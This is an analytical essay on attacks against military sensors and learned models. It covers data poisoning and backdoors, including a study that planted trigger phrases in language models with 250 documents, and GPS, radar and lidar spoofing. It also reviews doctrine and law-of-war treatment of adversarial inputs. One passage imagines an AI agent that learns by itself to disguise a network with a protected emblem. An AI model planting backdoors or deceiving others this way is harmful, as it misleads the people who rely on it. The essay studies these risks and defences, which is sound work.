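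An attacker can also poison data through Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles at known times. A false edit made just before an article is copied leaves moderators no time to remove it. This attack requires no break-in either, because anyone may edit Wikipedia. Delaying the copy until moderators have reviewed recent edits would help. For pictures and text gathered from the open web, NSA points out that there is no original version to compute a hash from. It suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different sites.

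This problem may be worse for militaries, because a surveillance detector can learn from pictures from the military's own drones, and the enemy has some control over what those drones see. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) uses the term "data collection attack" for poisoning that backdoors a model without inside access. Staging scenes for the drones to photograph would fit that description.

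Poisoning the training data by staging scenes wouldn't be easy, because the enemy can't choose the labels. If they paint orange squares on trucks, the drone's analysts will still label them as trucks, and the detector will learn to ignore the squares. The enemy would instead have to paint squares on real sheds, which analysts would correctly label "shed", and hope that the detector comes to rely on the squares.

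In the toy formula, a shed might have t = −0.8, so the answer is already right with w = 0 and training need not raise w much. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) makes the same point: without false labels, nothing forces the network to use the trigger. An early attack it describes put the trigger on 20% or 30% of the target class's pictures. *Narcissus* (2022) needed only 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the whole training set. With 50,000 pictures in ten equal classes, that is 25 pictures.

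An enemy who wants a detector to miss trucks could instead lay orange squares on bare ground, where the correct label is no box. *BadDet+* cites a 2023 attack that taught a detector to associate a trigger in the background with the absence of an object, so that it later ignored objects carrying the trigger.

Poisoning a surveillance dataset with staged scenes is plausible, but no one seems to have published a test of it on a real dataset. The enemy would also need the developer to select pictures of those scenes for training, a choice the enemy can't control.

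If it did work, access controls and hashes would not help, because the drone is authorised, nobody has altered the file, and the record of where the picture came from is accurate. NSA concedes that provenance metadata alone can't show whether content is true. It also advises screening the data for statistical anomalies before training, which is more likely to find odd squares in a field, though perhaps not if there are only 25 of them.

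### How far do the language-model results carry over?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest poisoning experiment of its kind. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the researchers checked whether the finished model wrote gibberish after seeing the phrase.

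The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they further trained existing models with 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples. The number of poisoned samples mattered much more than their share of the data, and the models still behaved normally without the trigger.

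These backdoors are narrow. The team did not test whether they would survive a commercial model's safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them.

The general lesson probably applies to image models too. In the toy formula, clean pictures don't push w back down, so adding more of them does little to dilute the poison. A buyer therefore shouldn't take comfort from the size of a training set. But the figure of 250 doesn't transfer to a drone's detector, for several reasons:

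- A trigger phrase is identical every time, while a painted square changes with height, angle and light. *BadDet+* cites a 2024 study in which triggers added digitally generalised poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. Adding pictures of physical triggers to the training data made the attack more effective.
- A detector has to find an object as well as name it. *DETOUR* (2026) says that this complexity is why researchers have studied backdoors in detectors less than in classifiers, and *CIS-BA* (2025) describes the field as still in its early stages.
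- A military training set may be far smaller than a web dataset, and analysts may look at every picture. In that case 250 strange ones would be easier to spot.

A military developer might also start from a public model trained on web pictures and train it further on its own pictures. Poisoned web pictures could then affect the drone through the pretrained model, if their effect persisted through the extra training.

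There is little public evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison them, and found none. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists four prominent cases in its memorandum on data poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the 2023 attacks on Wikipedia and LAION, the Pravda network and a study of warfarin dosing. None involves a military sensor, and the 2023 case is the work of Carlini and colleagues, who didn't poison the public data.

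### What the Pentagon's guide counts as poisoning

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, July 2025), guidance for people who secure and authorise AI systems, defines poisoning under "model poisoning", a term that NIST keeps for direct changes to a trained model. The entry begins "Attacker gains access to training environment" and lists what the attacker might do there: add data, change data or labels, or alter the learning process or the model. It adds that poisoned data can also arrive through a compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, or after the attacker gains initial access to the system.

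| How the bad data gets in | Unauthorised access? | What could stop it | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at the developer | Yes | Logins, logs, hashes | Yes, explicitly |
| Break-in at a supplier | Yes, on the supplier's network | The supplier's own security; signatures if the change comes after signing | Yes, as supply-chain compromise |
| Dishonest labeller | Arguable: the login is valid, but the changes are not | Vetting, spot checks | Probably, as supply-chain compromise |
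| Expired web domain | No | A hash of each original picture | Probably, if a public dataset counts as part of the supply chain |
| Scene staged for a drone | No | No access control or hash; perhaps anomaly screening | No, on a plain reading |

The definition is better than its opening words suggest, because "supply chain" is a broad term. DoD also names poisoned datasets as a threat when buying AI systems, and asks for documents on the origin and reliability of data. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that military policy simply treats poisoning as hacking.

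A staged scene still falls outside the definition, because no supplier has delivered anything bad and the enemy has gained access to nothing. DoD calls its threat tables a starting point rather than a complete analysis, so the omission doesn't prove that anyone thinks the threat is unreal. But the remedy listed beside the definition has the same gap. It consists of securing the training environment with configuration control, identification requirements and cryptography, and monitoring training so that the model learns from "the correct data". A picture of a real shed with an orange square on it, taken by the military's own drone and correctly labelled, would pass these checks.

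The guide adds that securing the supply chain is not enough, and that AI also needs testing in realistic, contested conditions. Such a test could expose a backdoor only if someone on the opposing side happened to use the right trigger or the testers searched the model for one.

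## Is electronic-warfare spoofing hacking, adversarial machine learning, or neither?

An opponent could also bring down the reconnaissance drone by sending it false navigation signals, without breaking into its network or fooling its vehicle detector. This is called spoofing, sending a false signal that a receiver or sensor accepts as real. Militaries treat it as part of electronic warfare, which DoD's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) defines as military action that uses electromagnetic or directed energy to control the electromagnetic spectrum or attack the enemy.

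Engineers often call it hacking as well. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) titled their account of one such attack *Drone Hack*, and a survey that covers navigation spoofing is titled *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025). But traditional spoofing requires neither unauthorised access nor a learned model, so it is neither hacking nor adversarial machine learning, though signals aimed at learned models are harder to classify.

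### How false signals capture a navigation receiver

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a repeating code at precisely known times. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming signal. The size of the shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, and therefore how far away the satellite is. With four satellites, the receiver can calculate its position and the time. A tracking loop then keeps each copy aligned with its signal.

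The spoofer takes over these loops. Shepard and colleagues built one that works in three steps:

1. It receives the real signals and transmits imitations that line up with them to within a few metres at the target's antenna. At first the imitations are too weak to affect the receiver.
2. It raises the power until the imitations are slightly stronger than the real signals, and the tracking loops lock on to them.
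3. It slowly shifts the imitations, and the loops follow.

The team regards a receiver as completely captured once each false signal is at least 10 decibels (ten times) stronger than the real one, or has shifted by 2 microseconds relative to it. At the speed of light, that shift corresponds to:

change in apparent distance to the satellite = 300,000,000 m/s × 0.000002 s = 600 m

In June 2012 the team tested the spoofer on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The drone hovered at about 18 m, and the spoofer was on a hilltop 620 m away. The false signals made the drone's navigation system register a climb, so the flight controller lowered the drone to compensate. A safety pilot was ready to take over.

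The drone had an altimeter and did not use the GPS height. But it still used vertical speed from GPS to estimate its height, and spoofing that speed was enough to force it down. A second sensor is little help if the system still uses false data from the first.

Shepard and colleagues achieved only short-term control, and say that steering a drone precisely is much harder than crashing it. They did not log in to any system or change any code. They did not attack a learned model either, because the navigation software was an extended Kalman filter, which combines sensor readings using equations that engineers wrote.

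Military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, which Shepard and colleagues consider extremely difficult to imitate. In 2011 an Iranian engineer said that Iran had captured a CIA drone by jamming its communication links and then spoofing its GPS. The team calls this claim "highly questionable" but mentions a conjecture that the spoofing might have worked if Iran had also jammed the military signals and the drone was programmed to fall back on the civilian ones.

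Digital signatures, a remedy taken from cybersecurity, would make civilian signals harder to fake. But an attacker can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late with the signature intact, so the receiver needs to check the signal's timing as well as its source.

### Replaying a radar pulse

Radar deception relies on such replays. A radar sends out a pulse, times the echo, and halves the round trip to get the distance. A deceiver on the target aircraft records the pulse in digital memory and transmits a copy. If the copy leaves 10 microseconds late, the radar registers an object behind the aircraft:

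added distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2 = 300,000,000 m/s × 0.00001 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 m

A radar that is already tracking the aircraft also receives the true echo, so the deceiver first returns each copy immediately, at higher power than the echo, and then increases the delay slightly with every pulse. The radar follows the stronger return away from the aircraft, much as the GPS receiver follows the imitation signals. When the deceiver switches off, the radar has lost its target and has to search again.

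The copy must reach the radar before the true echo to create a false object in front of the aircraft. The deceiver therefore has to predict the next pulse, which radar designers can prevent by varying the pulses or their timing.

Jamming is cruder than spoofing because it simply drowns out the real signal, usually with noise. A jammed GPS receiver loses its position and can warn the operator, while a spoofed one keeps reporting a position that is wrong. An attacker can do both at once, since false signals ten times stronger than the real ones effectively jam them. A simple power meter would detect signals that strong, but according to Shepard and colleagues it will typically miss imitations only slightly stronger than the real signals.

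### Interference computed against a learned model

Some receivers use a learned model to identify signals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) simulated an attack on a network that distinguishes 11 types of modulation, the way a transmitter encodes information on a radio wave. They computed a single waveform to add to every signal. At a tenth of the signal's power, this waveform halved the network's accuracy, while random noise of the same power reduced it far less.

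As in the toy classifier, the computed changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. The network's input is 256 numbers, so if it were linear with equally sized weights, noise would need √256 = 16 times the amplitude, or 256 times the power, to have the same typical effect. The actual advantage will be different because a real network isn't linear and a waveform that has to work on every signal can't be perfect for any of them.

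The attacker didn't need to know the model or match the transmitter's timing. When Sadeghi and Larsson computed the waveform on a substitute network and shifted it by a random amount, it worked almost as well as one computed on the target model and synchronized with the transmitter. A jammer can therefore repeat the waveform in a loop.

More recent work has moved from simulation to real transmissions. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tries to hide a drone from a system that detects its radio signals. The system turns the signals into a picture of frequency against time and runs an ordinary image detector on it. The attacker transmits a computed waveform alongside the drone's own signal, at about a tenth of that signal's power.

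The team tried this in an office, with a popular commercial drone and five detectors. The detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the drone's signals without the attack, and between 71.5% and 100% with it. Even during the attack, they found most of the signals from three other drones. The attacker knew which five designs the defender might use, but had trained substitutes on different data.

These numbers are much better for the attacker than most results with printed patterns, but the test was easy in several respects. The drone was idle, on a fixed channel, and only 3 to 7 m from the antenna. The team also doesn't report transmitting plain noise for comparison. In their digital tests, noise of the same power had almost no effect, but it was spread across the whole band, and noise concentrated on the drone's channel might have done more. The digital results were also less consistent. For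 another drone, two of the five detectors still had an average precision of 0.90 or more under attack.

A sender can also disguise its own transmissions. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an enemy on the battlefield adding small computed changes to its signals so that an eavesdropper's neural network can't identify the modulation.

### False objects in lidar

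Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from them. An attacker who fires a laser into the sensor at the right moment adds points where there is nothing. For a false object 5 m away, the pulse has to arrive 33 billionths of a second after the sensor fires:

delay = 2 × 5 m ÷ 300,000,000 m/s ≈ 33 nanoseconds

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attacker who does not touch the sensor or interfere with its digital data.

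Attackers can aim the false points at different kinds of software. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an attack on a neural network that detects objects. The attacker placed false points about 5 m in front of a self-driving car, and the network reported a vehicle there 75% of the time. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked localisation software, which works out where a car is by matching the point cloud to a map. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three algorithms. This kind of matching is normally geometric and doesn't require a learned model.

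The same laser can therefore be used for an attack that is adversarial machine learning and for one that is not, so the equipment alone doesn't determine how to classify an attack.

### Three questions, six cases

Sorting attacks by what they exploit is more useful. An attack can exploit an access right, such as a password or a permission to change files; the physics or protocol of a sensor, such as the lack of proof of origin in civilian GPS signals; or what a model has learned. For six attacks, the table shows which of these each one exploits.

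| Attack | An access right? | The sensor's physics or protocol? | What the model learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the ground station with a stolen password | Yes | No | No |
| False GPS signals | No | Yes | No |
| Computed interference against a drone detector | No | No; the receiver records the signal correctly | Yes |
| Laser pulses that make a neural network report a false vehicle | No | Yes | Yes |
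| A mirror that redirects a lidar beam | No | Yes | Usually not |
| A decoy tank | No | Yes, if the decoy looks real in the sensor data | Yes, if a person would see through it |

The question has two answers for the laser attack because the attack has two stages. The sensor must first accept the false pulses, and the network must then interpret a limited number of points as a vehicle. The defender can intervene at either stage, but a sensor that rejects the pulses protects every program that uses its data, while a more robust network helps only against this kind of false object.

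*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors, which require no electronics, both to hide real objects from lidar and to create plausible false ones. The sensor times the light correctly, but the calculation of the object's position assumes that the beam travelled in a straight line. If the false object has the right shape, even a perfect model would report it as an object.

How to classify the decoy tank can depend on the quality of the decoy. A useful test is whether a trained person looking at the same data would make the same mistake. An inflatable tank with a heater inside may look exactly like a tank to both ordinary and thermal cameras. If nothing in the data gives the decoy away, retraining the model won't help, and the defender needs a different sensor or a closer look. If the decoy is a sheet of plywood that the detector labels a tank but a person would not, the weakness is in what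 the model learned.

*SoK* (2022), a review of sensor attacks on robotic vehicles, uses "spoofing" for more than false signals. It counts placing ordinary objects in chosen positions as a lidar-spoofing technique, because the objects add points to the lidar data that mislead the model. Under the three questions, this is closer to a painted roof than to a false GPS signal. Policy documents also use "spoofing" loosely.

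### Where US doctrine draws the line

US doctrine separates cyberspace operations from electronic warfare, which it now calls electromagnetic warfare, but the definitions overlap. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Defense Primer* (2024), DoD defines cyberspace as interdependent networks of information technology and the data in them, including computer systems and embedded processors. Cyberspace operations use cyberspace capabilities mainly to achieve objectives in or through that domain. Electronic warfare, as DoD defined it in 2014, depends on electromagnetic or directed energy.

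A GPS spoofer uses electromagnetic energy, so it belongs to electronic warfare. But it also changes data in an embedded processor, which is part of cyberspace. DoD recognised this overlap in its 2014 policy, which defined "navigation warfare" as a coordinated use of space, cyberspace and electronic-warfare operations.

Computed interference against a neural network would also count as electronic warfare, since the definition doesn't depend on what software the receiver runs. The painted roof is less certain. It transmits nothing, which suggests that it falls outside the definition. But militaries have long treated chaff, the strips of reflective material that aircraft drop to confuse radar, as electronic warfare, even though it only reflects energy that somebody else transmitted.

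The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) lists electromagnetic warfare and cyberspace as separate mission areas, but calls for closely integrating them in planning because most military systems contain components that depend on both. A joint commander normally has a standing cell to coordinate all activity in the spectrum. The Army goes further and plans cyberspace and electromagnetic warfare "as a unified effort".

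A commander may have the same staff plan a network intrusion and a GPS spoofing mission, but the same test may not find the weaknesses each one exploits.

### Electronic warfare as a model for evasion

There is a good case that physical evasion resembles electronic warfare more than it resembles network intrusion. In both evasion and electronic warfare, the attacker changes what a sensor receives, and the defender can't stop this by controlling access. Electronic-warfare engineers also expect each defence to last only until the enemy adapts.

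Lidar research already shows this pattern. Early attackers had to time their pulses to the sensor's own. Newer sensors randomise their timing and mark their pulses so that they can tell them from an attacker's. But the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an attack on these sensors that makes objects disappear without any synchronisation. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attack that fires pulses much faster than the sensor does and turns nearly the whole point cloud into random noise. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger attack on localisation and a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of movement with that of the vehicle's inertial sensors.

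Defenders of radio classifiers are in a similar contest with attackers. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests a method for cleaning signals before they reach the network. The tests cover 24 types of modulation and several kinds of attack.

Electronic warfare also has institutions for this contest. DoD's 2014 policy required the armed services to evaluate every capability that depends on the spectrum for vulnerability to hostile activity, and to test it in a realistic electromagnetic environment. It also required checks throughout a system's life and assigned an intelligence official to manage a database of observed signals for reprogramming equipment. For the drone's detector, this would mean attacking it before deployment, collecting examples of enemy patterns in the field, and retraining it as those patterns change.

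One weakness of the comparison, though, is that a realistic electromagnetic environment may contain only ordinary jamming, and a model that withstands noise can still fail against a waveform computed to fool it. Electronic-warfare testers would also need people who know how to attack learned models, a skill their existing methods don't provide.

Reprogramming is also more predictable than retraining. An engineer who adds an enemy radar to a warning receiver's library can usually check that entry and leave the others alone, but retraining a detector on new patterns can change its behaviour on everything else. Intelligence agencies can also record a jammer's signal, because a jammer has to transmit to work, whereas a painted roof transmits nothing and, if it works, the detector doesn't flag it.

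Electronic warfare also does not cover all of adversarial machine learning. Its methods are of little use against a stolen model file or a dishonest labeller, which cybersecurity is better suited to handle. Data poisoning through staged scenes would be difficult for either field to handle, because the sensor receives an accurate picture and the damage appears only after training.

The official duties are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the 2014 directive was due to expire in March 2024 unless DoD reissued or cancelled it first, and a duty to test doesn't show that anyone ran the tests. The most useful thing to copy from electronic warfare when dealing with evasion is probably the habit of testing repeatedly against an enemy who adapts. Cybersecurity testers could adopt that habit too, and some already do when they attack networks.

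## Does the law of war treat an adversarial input as a ruse, perfidy or a cyber operation?

The owner of the painted truck also needs to know whether the paint is legal. The law of war, which covered deception long before computers existed, judges a deception mostly by what it leads the enemy to believe and whom it harms. The same technique can therefore be a lawful ruse in one case and a war crime in another.

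The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. By April 2010, 169 states had joined it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States is not a party. But lawyers generally regard the protocol's rule against perfidy as customary law, which binds all states, as the US Marine Corps lawyer Price (2020) explains.

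### The rules

- Perfidy (Article 37): It is illegal to kill, injure or capture an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to trust that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. An example is approaching under a flag of truce and then opening fire.
- Ruses (also Article 37): Armies may mislead the enemy if they break no other rule and don't invite that kind of trust. The treaty's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.
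- Protective emblems (Article 38): Nobody may misuse the red cross, the flag of truce or similar signs, even if no one gets hurt.
- Enemy uniforms and flags (Article 39): Armies may not use these while attacking, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. Some lawyers accept only the ban on using them in attacks.
- Attack (Article 49): Attacks are "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".
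- Distinction and precaution (Articles 48, 51, 57 and 58): Each side must distinguish civilians from combatants and take constant care to spare civilians. An attacker must also check that the target is lawful, choose means that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). A defender must protect the civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

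Classifying an act as an attack therefore has practical consequences, because only an attacker has to check the target and weigh proportionality.

No treaty deals specifically with adversarial inputs. On computers in general, lawyers often use the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017), in which a group of experts restated existing law as numbered rules. The manual is expert opinion, and no state has adopted it as its official view. Rule 92 defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation that one can reasonably expect to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Rule 122 bans killing or injuring by perfidy, and Rule 123 permits ruses. According to Völkerrechtsblog's profile *Jonathan Kwik*, another group of experts is working on a manual about AI in warfare, in a project that runs from 2025 to 2027.

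The second of the two parts of the Rule 92 definition, violent effects, is fairly settled. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a toolkit entry from the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre, explains that an operation can be an attack because of its violent effects, even if its means are not violent.

The first part is harder to apply to paint. The experts define a cyber operation much as DoD does, by its use of cyber capabilities and its objectives in cyberspace. The means must matter as well as the effect, because bombing a data centre affects computers and lawyers don't call that a cyber operation. On that reading, the painted roof is not a cyber operation even though it has its effect inside a computer, while breaking into a server to corrupt training data is.

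### A pattern that hides a tank

Suppose the drone is now armed, its detector selects targets, and a pattern makes the detector miss a tank. This looks like camouflage, which Article 37 lists as a ruse. The tank's crew has not claimed any legal protection, so there is no perfidy.

Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) gives the most detailed legal analysis of adversarial inputs, which he calls "adversarials". He notes that most countermeasures against enemy technology are lawful ruses, and that an expert manual on air warfare lists false optical signals as an example.

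Hiding a tank could count as an attack only if the term covers acts that directly harm the enemy's military capacity, even without causing injury or damage. Some lawyers hold this broad view, which Kwik mentions but does not insist on. Under it, if shutting down an air-defence system by computer is an attack, blinding a detector might be one too. But the same reasoning would make an effective smokescreen an attack, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that lists camouflage among the permitted ruses. Kwik adds that the answer would make little practical difference, since hiding a tank creates little extra risk for civilians.

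The risk is greater if the drone has already fired and its missile loses the tank and hits a house. Kwik cites an argument by William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force Legal Services, who calls this a "parry". The tank's owner has turned violence away from its intended target but has not used the missile as a weapon. Boothby takes a similar view in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), a short response to a new research project of Kwik's, where he argues that the side that fired a weapon probably remains the attacker if the other side deflects it without directing it at something else.

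Boothby leaves open what follows if the missile lands in a neighbouring country. One or both sides might have broken the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force against other states, and it may matter whether they knew where the missile would go.

A detector that misses a tank may have labelled it a bush or a civilian car. The tank's owner usually can't see the label and knows only that the pattern works. Kwik therefore separates people who knowingly force a protected label, such as "civilian car", from those who just want to avoid the label "tank". An intention to abuse the law is easier to establish in the first group.

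### A tank that only a machine takes for an ambulance

Now suppose the owner does choose the label. The pattern makes the detector classify the tank as an ambulance, although anyone looking at the video would see a tank. An autonomous gun therefore does not fire, and the tank's crew drives up and kills the soldiers behind the gun.

If soldiers had painted a red cross on the tank to fool human gunners, they would have committed perfidy. It is less clear whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy.

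The experts behind the Tallinn manuals considered a similar case, in which malware kills an enemy commander through his pacemaker. In the 2013 edition, quoted in Infosec Institute's *Jus in Cyber Bello*, the malware is disguised as coming from a legitimate medical source and the enemy's computer network accepts it. Most of the experts thought this broke the rule against perfidy because it betrayed the computer system's confidence. The experts split again in the 2017 edition, with the minority arguing that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

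Price defends the minority with several arguments:

- The treaty refers to the adversary as a person, someone whom a deception can "lead" to "believe" something and whom an enemy can kill, injure or capture. Computers don't have beliefs, and armies seize objects rather than capturing them.
- The US rule for military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".
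- Software accepts an input because the input meets certain conditions. Programmers could make a log file read "accepted due to civilian status", but the software would still work the same way.
- The ban on perfidy is meant to keep enemies able to trust each other enough to make peace, and to protect people such as civilians. Price sees no reason for the law to help armies trust their own computers.

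Price admits that his reading can look arbitrary. Malware disguised as a pacemaker update is perfidy if the victim first has to accept the update on a phone, but not if the pacemaker installs updates automatically, even though the same malware kills the victim in both cases. Price answers that the offence lies in the deception rather than the death, because the law already allows armies to kill enemy combatants.

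Kwik also prefers the human reading because, he argues, machines can't be fooled and only execute their programming. But he says the law could instead treat the machine as an extension of the will of the side that uses it (the deployer), so that deceiving the machine would count as deceiving its commander.

The wording of the rules favours Price and Kwik, especially the phrase "one or more persons". The argument from purpose is weaker for the ambulance than for the pacemaker. A pacemaker doesn't check whether anyone has legal protection, while a gun that spares ambulances was designed to respect their protection. If enemies exploit that restraint, commanders may switch it off, which would endanger real ambulances. The ban on perfidy is partly meant to prevent this. Price recognises the danger, and mentions a sticker that a weapon reads as a red cross but a person cannot see. He would address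 it by changing the rules on emblems.

Price also compares computer systems with passwords. Armies may use stolen enemy passwords, because the law expects their owners to guard and change them. Armies generally may not fight in enemy uniforms, because uniforms can't identify soldiers who hide them or keep changing them. What a model has learned about ambulances is stored in a file that the deployer can guard like a password, but retraining a model is much less reliable than changing a password. The comparison therefore supports the human reading less strongly for models than for ordinary computer systems.

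Kwik thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the detector's label, since the pattern has then deceived a person. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), he asks whether the same is true when commanders rely on an AI intelligence network to choose targets. The tank's crew may not know whether a person will see the label, so they may not know which rule applies to their paint.

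Even on the majority's view, Article 37 applies only if the deception leads to someone's death, injury or capture, so a tank crew that uses the ambulance label only to drive away has not broken the ban.

Article 38 has no such condition. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese imagined an AI agent that defends a military network and learns on its own to disguise it as a Red Cross network. They concluded that Article 38's ban is absolute, so it probably doesn't matter whether the disguise deceives a person or another AI system.

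But the website in their example displays the actual emblem, and the tank does not. If a detector recognises ambulances by their shape, the pattern need not imitate an emblem. Price suggests extending the rule to images that a machine classifies as an emblem, which implies that he doesn't think it covers them now. The Tallinn experts could not even agree whether an email from a false "@icrc.org" address counts as misuse when it doesn't show the emblem.

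One argument for a wider reading is that an annex to the protocol allows medical aircraft to identify themselves by radio and radar transponder, so the law already recognises signs that equipment reads. But states agreed on those signals, which they have not done for any computed pattern. If both articles are read narrowly, the tank example violates neither.

Kwik and Wiese describe the Red Cross's Authenticated Digital Emblem, a certificate-based sign that software can verify. If vehicles carried something similar, a weapon could check a digital signature instead of judging by appearance. This is one of the few places where a cybersecurity tool would deal directly with an evasion attack. However, a weapon should not fire on an ambulance just because the ambulance's transmitter is broken.

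The opponent could also make the detector report dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the deployer calls off a strike as disproportionate. Using real civilians this way is human shielding, which is illegal. Kwik's first instinct is that inventing civilians isn't human shielding, because nobody is in danger. He compares the trick to spreading a false rumour that civilians live next to an arms depot, but accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

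### Civilians whom a machine takes for combatants

In Kwik's best-known fictional example, an army called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with AI-controlled guns. Its enemy, Beta, makes toy turtles with a pattern that makes the guns classify them as rifles, and has a vendor hand them out at the market. The guns shoot dozens of civilians carrying the turtles home.

Kwik took the idea from a 2017 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which researchers printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% confidence, even when they turned it around. He writes that the incident in his story could happen today. That seems to overestimate Beta, which would need a pattern that works on guns it can't test, and printed patterns have transferred poorly between models. The legal question doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is.

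Beta intended the guns to kill civilians, and they did, although Beta neither fired a shot nor took control of them. Kwik concludes that distributing the turtles was itself an attack, carried out through Alpha's weapons. Beta has therefore broken Article 51's ban on attacking civilians, and those responsible may have committed a war crime. This seems right, because Article 49 doesn't require attackers to use their own weapons. Using the turtles is not perfidy, because they don't cause the guns to classify anyone as protected, and it is not a lawful ruse, because it breaks Article 51.

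The answer is less obvious if Beta only wants the guns to waste ammunition. It might put patterns on roofs that make houses look like tanks, without caring whether anyone is inside. Kwik finds a precedent in the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence, presumably to protect military targets, and German bombers hit civilian neighbourhoods as a result.

Dinstein and Dahl's Oslo Manual, another restatement of the law by experts, offers a test for hackers who interfere with an enemy weapon. In its chapter *Remote and Autonomous Weapons* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020), a hacker who takes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent and for as long as the control lasts. With only partial control, the result depends on the hacker's state of mind:

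- Hackers who knowingly direct the weapon at targets they have chosen are responsible for the consequences.
- The same is true of those who intend the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately.
- Hackers who only foreseeably make the enemy's attacks indiscriminate probably break the general duties of care in Articles 57 and 58. The experts do not say that responsibility for the attack passes to them.

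Kwik applies this test to adversarial inputs but disagrees with the last point. He thinks that if Beta can foresee that its patterns will draw fire onto houses, it should have all the duties of an attacker, including weighing proportionality. He reasons that even a careful deployer may be unable to notice the pattern before the weapon fires. If Beta has no such duties, nobody who knows about the danger has to weigh it.

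Kwik's position on intention has some support. The CCDCOE notes that few lawyers think an attack requires a purpose to cause harm, and foreseeable violence is also enough under the Tallinn definition. But his rule could also cover decoys, which are lawful ruses, because any decoy near a town may foreseeably draw fire towards civilians. Kwik's reason for shifting responsibility is strongest when the deployer can't see the trick. It is weaker for the bright, obvious patches that researchers have mostly produced, because a person checking the video could spot them.

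Boothby's 2026 response is closer to the Oslo test. He sees a strong argument that a side becomes the attacker if it takes full control of an enemy weapon and uses it against that enemy. He expects many cases between deflection and full control to be difficult, and hopes Kwik's project will help clarify them.

Both sides have duties whichever of them is the attacker, and neither can excuse its own violations by pointing to the other's. If the turtles are Beta's attack, Alpha must still monitor its guns, intervene when they endanger civilians, and make them resistant to such tricks. If Alpha is the attacker, Beta still must not set off a massacre it can plainly foresee.

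Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to tricks it could have foreseen and identified, so testing matters legally. Article 36 requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal to use, and a state that never exposed its detector to hostile patterns would find it hard to argue that nobody could have found the weakness.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because a prosecutor has to prove what someone knew or intended. Beta can remove its patterns after the shooting, and only Alpha has the guns' records. Kwik suggests using the technique itself as evidence. A backdoor with a carefully chosen trigger, for example, gives its maker so much control that the result was almost certainly intended.

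This approach may not work for some systems. In his 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, Kwik describes an intruder that sends false messages to a swarm of drones. The drones influence each other in ways that neither side can predict, so a test based on foreseeability may not identify anyone as responsible. If an attacker instead corrupts a chatbot that advises an officer, the officer makes the final decision, so the result also depends on whether it was reasonable to follow the advice.

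### Data poisoned before the war

Suppose an opponent poisons the drone's training data in peacetime, so that two years later the detector labels any truck marked with an orange square as a shed. The law of war mostly doesn't apply when the data is poisoned, because there is no armed conflict. The poisoning falls under the UN Charter and other peacetime rules, including respect for the sovereignty of other states.

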